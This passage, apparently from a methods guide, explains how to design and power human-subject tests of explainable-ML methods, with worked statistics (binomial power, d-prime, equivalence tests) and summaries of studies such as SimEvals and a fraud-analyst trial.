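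The researchers also need a group that judges the same cases with the model's predictions but without explanations. Otherwise they might credit the explanations with a result that the predictions alone could have produced. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) criticises a well-known trial for lacking such a group. In that trial, five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions with explanations. But the trial compared this with unaided judgement, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

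An experiment can include a group that sees meaningless explanations, to test whether any highlighting would have the same effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Heat maps over the text raised their accuracy by ten percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but random highlighting raised it by seven (3 to 10). Without the random highlighting, the researchers could have attributed all ten points to what the heat maps highlighted.

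### How many judgements the test needs

If a radiologist who can't tell the models apart makes 20 choices, the number she gets right follows a binomial distribution with a probability of one half. The chance of at least 15 correct answers is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} 0.5^{20} = 0.021$$

The chance of guessing at least 14 of 20 answers correctly is 0.058, so a radiologist needs 15 to beat guessing at the 5% level. A radiologist with modest ability, who is right 60% of the time in the long run, would reach 15 in only 13% of such tests, while one who is right 75% of the time would reach it in 62%.

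Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the ability is real. For a true rate $p$ and a two-sided test at the 5% level, they need approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

independent judgements. With $p = 0.6$ this is 194. A one-sided test would need about 153, but would not detect radiologists who are consistently wrong because they have confused the models' labels.

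The share of correct answers depends partly on the format of the test, so researchers often convert it to a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"). Suppose each X-ray output gives the radiologist an impression on some scale, such as how much of the highlighting lies outside the lungs. The impressions vary from case to case, and $d'$ is the distance between the two models' averages, in standard deviations. In a choice between two outputs, the radiologist compares two impressions, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The share of correct answers $p_c$ is therefore

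$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(p_c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is its inverse. For 76% correct, $z$ is 0.706 and $d'$ is about 1.

| True share of correct answers | $d'$ | Independent judgements for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 194 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 47 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 27 |

Small studies, such as Im and colleagues' test of saliency maps, can detect only obvious differences. Comparing two groups of people, as they did, takes more judgements to detect the same difference than testing one group against a known chance rate.

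### Repeated judgements by one expert

Experts are scarce, so researchers will want many judgements from each one. But 200 answers from ten radiologists provide less information than one answer each from 200 radiologists.

In an extreme hypothetical case, researchers ask ten radiologists, 20 times each, which of two models will work better at another hospital. All ten notice that one model highlights bones, but they don't know what this implies, so each picks a model at random and gives the same answer every time. If seven happen to pick the right model, 140 of the 200 answers are correct. A test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value below one in ten million. But the radiologists made only ten independent guesses, and the chance of at least seven being right is 17%.

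Labelled examples largely prevent this, because radiologists no longer have to guess which style belongs to which model. Experts will still differ in ability. An average of 60% could mean that all ten radiologists have a slight ability, or that two always know the answer and eight are guessing. Christensen writes the second case as

$$p_c = p_g + p_d(1 - p_g)$$

where $p_g$ is the guessing rate and $p_d$ is the share of people who can discriminate. He regards a strict division into people who always know and people who always guess as almost always unrealistic. Even so, the two cases have different implications for a hospital, so the researchers should report each radiologist's score as well as the average.

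A standard correction estimates how many independent judgements the data are worth. If each expert makes $m$ judgements and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same expert, then $N$ judgements are worth about

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ten radiologists make 20 judgements each, and judgements by the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 answers are equivalent to only 69 independent judgements. The researchers would need 29 radiologists to reach the equivalent of 194. They can also model the differences between people directly. In a thesis on sensory tests, Linander describes mixed models that estimate differences between products and between individuals on the $d'$ scale. For X-rays, the analysis should also allow for differences between cases, because one unusual X-ray could lead every radiologist to the same answer.

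### What a null result shows

A radiologist who gets 10 of 20 right may still be able to tell the models apart, because someone with a true rate of 60% would score 10 or lower 24% of the time. A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful effect or that the study was too small to find one. Concluding from such a result that there is no effect is one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

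An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The researchers first choose bounds within which any effect would be too small to matter. They then test separately whether the effect could be above the upper bound or below the lower one. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, which is why the earlier check on matched accuracy used a 90% interval. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the bounds in advance.

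For detection, the upper bound usually matters most. Suppose the researchers decide that a rate below 60% is too low to be useful. The table shows what they could conclude from different results, again assuming independent judgements.

| Correct answers | p-value for "no better than 50%" | p-value for "60% or better" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.59 | 0.24 | Inconclusive |
| 100 of 200 | 0.53 | 0.003 | Any ability is below 60% |
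| 110 of 200 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Inconclusive |
| 1,080 of 2,000 | <0.001 | <0.001 | A real ability, but below 60% |

The right bound depends on how experts will use the models. A radiologist who can identify the right model from a single X-ray 60% of the time would identify it about 92% of the time after forming an overall opinion from 50 independent cases. If a hospital expects its staff to notice a change of model over several weeks, it should choose a stricter bound than 60%. However, a bound of 55% would require about four times as many judgements.

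### Checking that the outputs contain a signal

Radiologists might also fail because there was nothing in the outputs to find. Researchers can check for this first with a computer program in the participant's place. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their version of this check SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. collect exactly what each participant would see, with the correct answer to each question;
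2. train a program to predict the answers from this information;
3. measure its accuracy on questions it has not seen.

They ran the check on several tasks and compared the results with those of crowdworkers, using 20 crowdworkers for each type of information. One task was to say whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price a model predicted. Another was to say whether a model that predicts income was trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced the true age of some high earners. The table shows the program's accuracy with the most information it received.

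| Information shown | Price: program | Price: people | Faulty data: program | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The program correctly identified which explanations would help people most with each task. It also showed how many cases people would need to see. It detected the faulty data 63.2% of the time when given SHAP values for one person, 84% for ten people and 99.8% for 100. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the crowdworkers graphs that each summarised 1,000 people.

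But the program's accuracy did not predict how well people would do. With SHAP, the program detected the faulty data every time, while people were right two-thirds of the time. With LIME, the program was right three-quarters of the time, while people were right about half the time. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to pay attention only to large differences between types of explanation.

Programs can combine many numbers at once, which people find difficult. In pilot studies of the furniture task, participants struggled when an item had three or more features, so the final version used two. When the instructions described importance scores in more detail, several participants treated this description as a strategy and stopped learning from feedback. The program also doesn't account for whether an explanation is faithful, so it could recommend one that would mislead people.

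A program can also fail where an expert would succeed. A radiologist has years of training, while a program that has seen only a few hundred outputs might not learn which shadows matter. If the program fails, researchers should try more data or a better program before concluding that the outputs contain no signal.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a dog-breed classifier trained on random labels, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used. The program detected the fault more than 95% of the time from the predictions, but only 50% to 65% of the time from saliency maps. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had also relied mainly on the predictions.

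To adapt the method to two X-ray models, researchers would train the program to identify which model produced each output. Watson and colleagues did something similar, but reported training accuracy. Accuracy on new outputs would be better evidence of a signal that a radiologist could learn from examples.

Some researchers now use language models as simulated raters instead. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reports that the choice of predictive model accounted for about 28% of the variation in their ratings of explanations for transparency, about 6% for faithfulness, and under 2% for the other six qualities. These ratings have no correct answer, so they can't show whether the explanations contain enough information to identify a model.

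### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the available information. The researchers specify what is unknown (the state $s$), the possible actions $a$, and the payoff $u(a,s)$ for each combination. An ideal decision-maker who sees a signal $v$ and knows all the relevant probabilities earns, on average,

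$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\right]$$

The value of the signal is $R_V$ minus $R_\varnothing$, the best possible average payoff without the signal. No human who relies on the same signal can beat $R_V$ on average.

In a test with two X-ray models, the state is which model produced the output, and the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without any signal, the best average payoff is 0.5. Suppose model A's saliency map highlights the corner of the image in 30% of X-rays and model B's in 10%, and the maps don't otherwise differ. An ideal radiologist who sees one map answers "A" if it highlights the corner and "B" if it doesn't. She is right on 30% of model A's maps and 90% of model B's, or 60% overall. If she instead saw ten maps from the same model and answered "A" whenever at least two highlighted the corner, she would be right about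 79% of the time. The researchers could therefore learn before recruiting anyone that single maps would make the test too hard.

Guo and colleagues show that an explanation doesn't help an ideal decision-maker diagnose a patient if they already have the case's features and the model's prediction. The explanation is calculated from those, so it can't add information about the patient. It can only help real people notice what they would otherwise miss. But an explanation can add information when the task is to tell two models apart, because it also depends on which model produced it.

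The method also compares an explanation's ideal value with its actual effect on people's decisions. The human-complementary value is the information in the explanation that people's unaided decisions don't already reflect. The behavioural value is the measured change in their performance when they receive the explanation. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew. The measured effect on accuracy was between −2 and +1 percentage points, so checking the human-complementary value first could have helped the researchers avoid an unpromising experiment.

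A high theoretical value doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A separate language model, standing in for a human decision-maker, had to identify whether a model had seen toxic comments, using a list of the internal features that most influenced it. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, yet the decision-maker's accuracy rose by only two points with three features and four points with five. The experiment shows that a decision-maker can leave most of the available information unused, but it doesn't show how well people would do.

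This calculation and SimEvals both measure how well experts could tell the models apart using the material they are shown. Neither includes the effects of fatigue, belief bias or a confusing display, so researchers still have to test people.

### Testing experts in their own work

A laboratory test can also misrepresent what experts would do at work. Application-grounded evaluation addresses this by having experts do their real task, with real data and a measure of success that matters to their employer. Amarasinghe and colleagues used it to revisit a 2021 study, which had concluded that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate when reviewing credit-card purchases for an online shop.

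The same analysts took part again, reviewing new purchases. In the earlier study, half of the purchases were fraudulent. This time the researchers used the real rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions instead of accuracy. An approved fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase's value, while a blocked legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value, because the customer might pay another way or never return.

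The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. Some ups and downs between conditions would be expected by chance, so the table is most useful for its overall pattern.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Details and model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
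| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but they still missed about as many frauds, so the revenue lost did not noticeably fall. Adding explanations made the analysts more confident but did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality. Explanations from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase, respectively.

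The analysts rated the quality of their information much lower with random or irrelevant explanations than with real ones, although the model and the type of data were the same throughout. The irrelevant explanations cited details such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp. The analysts evidently noticed the poor explanations, but their decisions were about as good as before. The researchers found no significant differences between the three real explanation methods on any measure.

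The explanations may have helped modestly, although Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that they did not. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the researchers did not report an equivalence test. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP the first of the explanations and the meaningless ones last, so they may have been slower with TreeSHAP partly because explanations were new to them. With three analysts, all from one company, the study can't show how other experts would respond.

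The evidence that explanations slow analysts down is firmer, because the effect held after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and for the value of each purchase. A hospital could run a comparable test by having radiologists work through past X-rays at their normal pace, with the usual mix of healthy and sick patients, and switching the model on some days without telling them. It would record whether the radiologists report a change, how long they take and whether their diagnoses differ between models.
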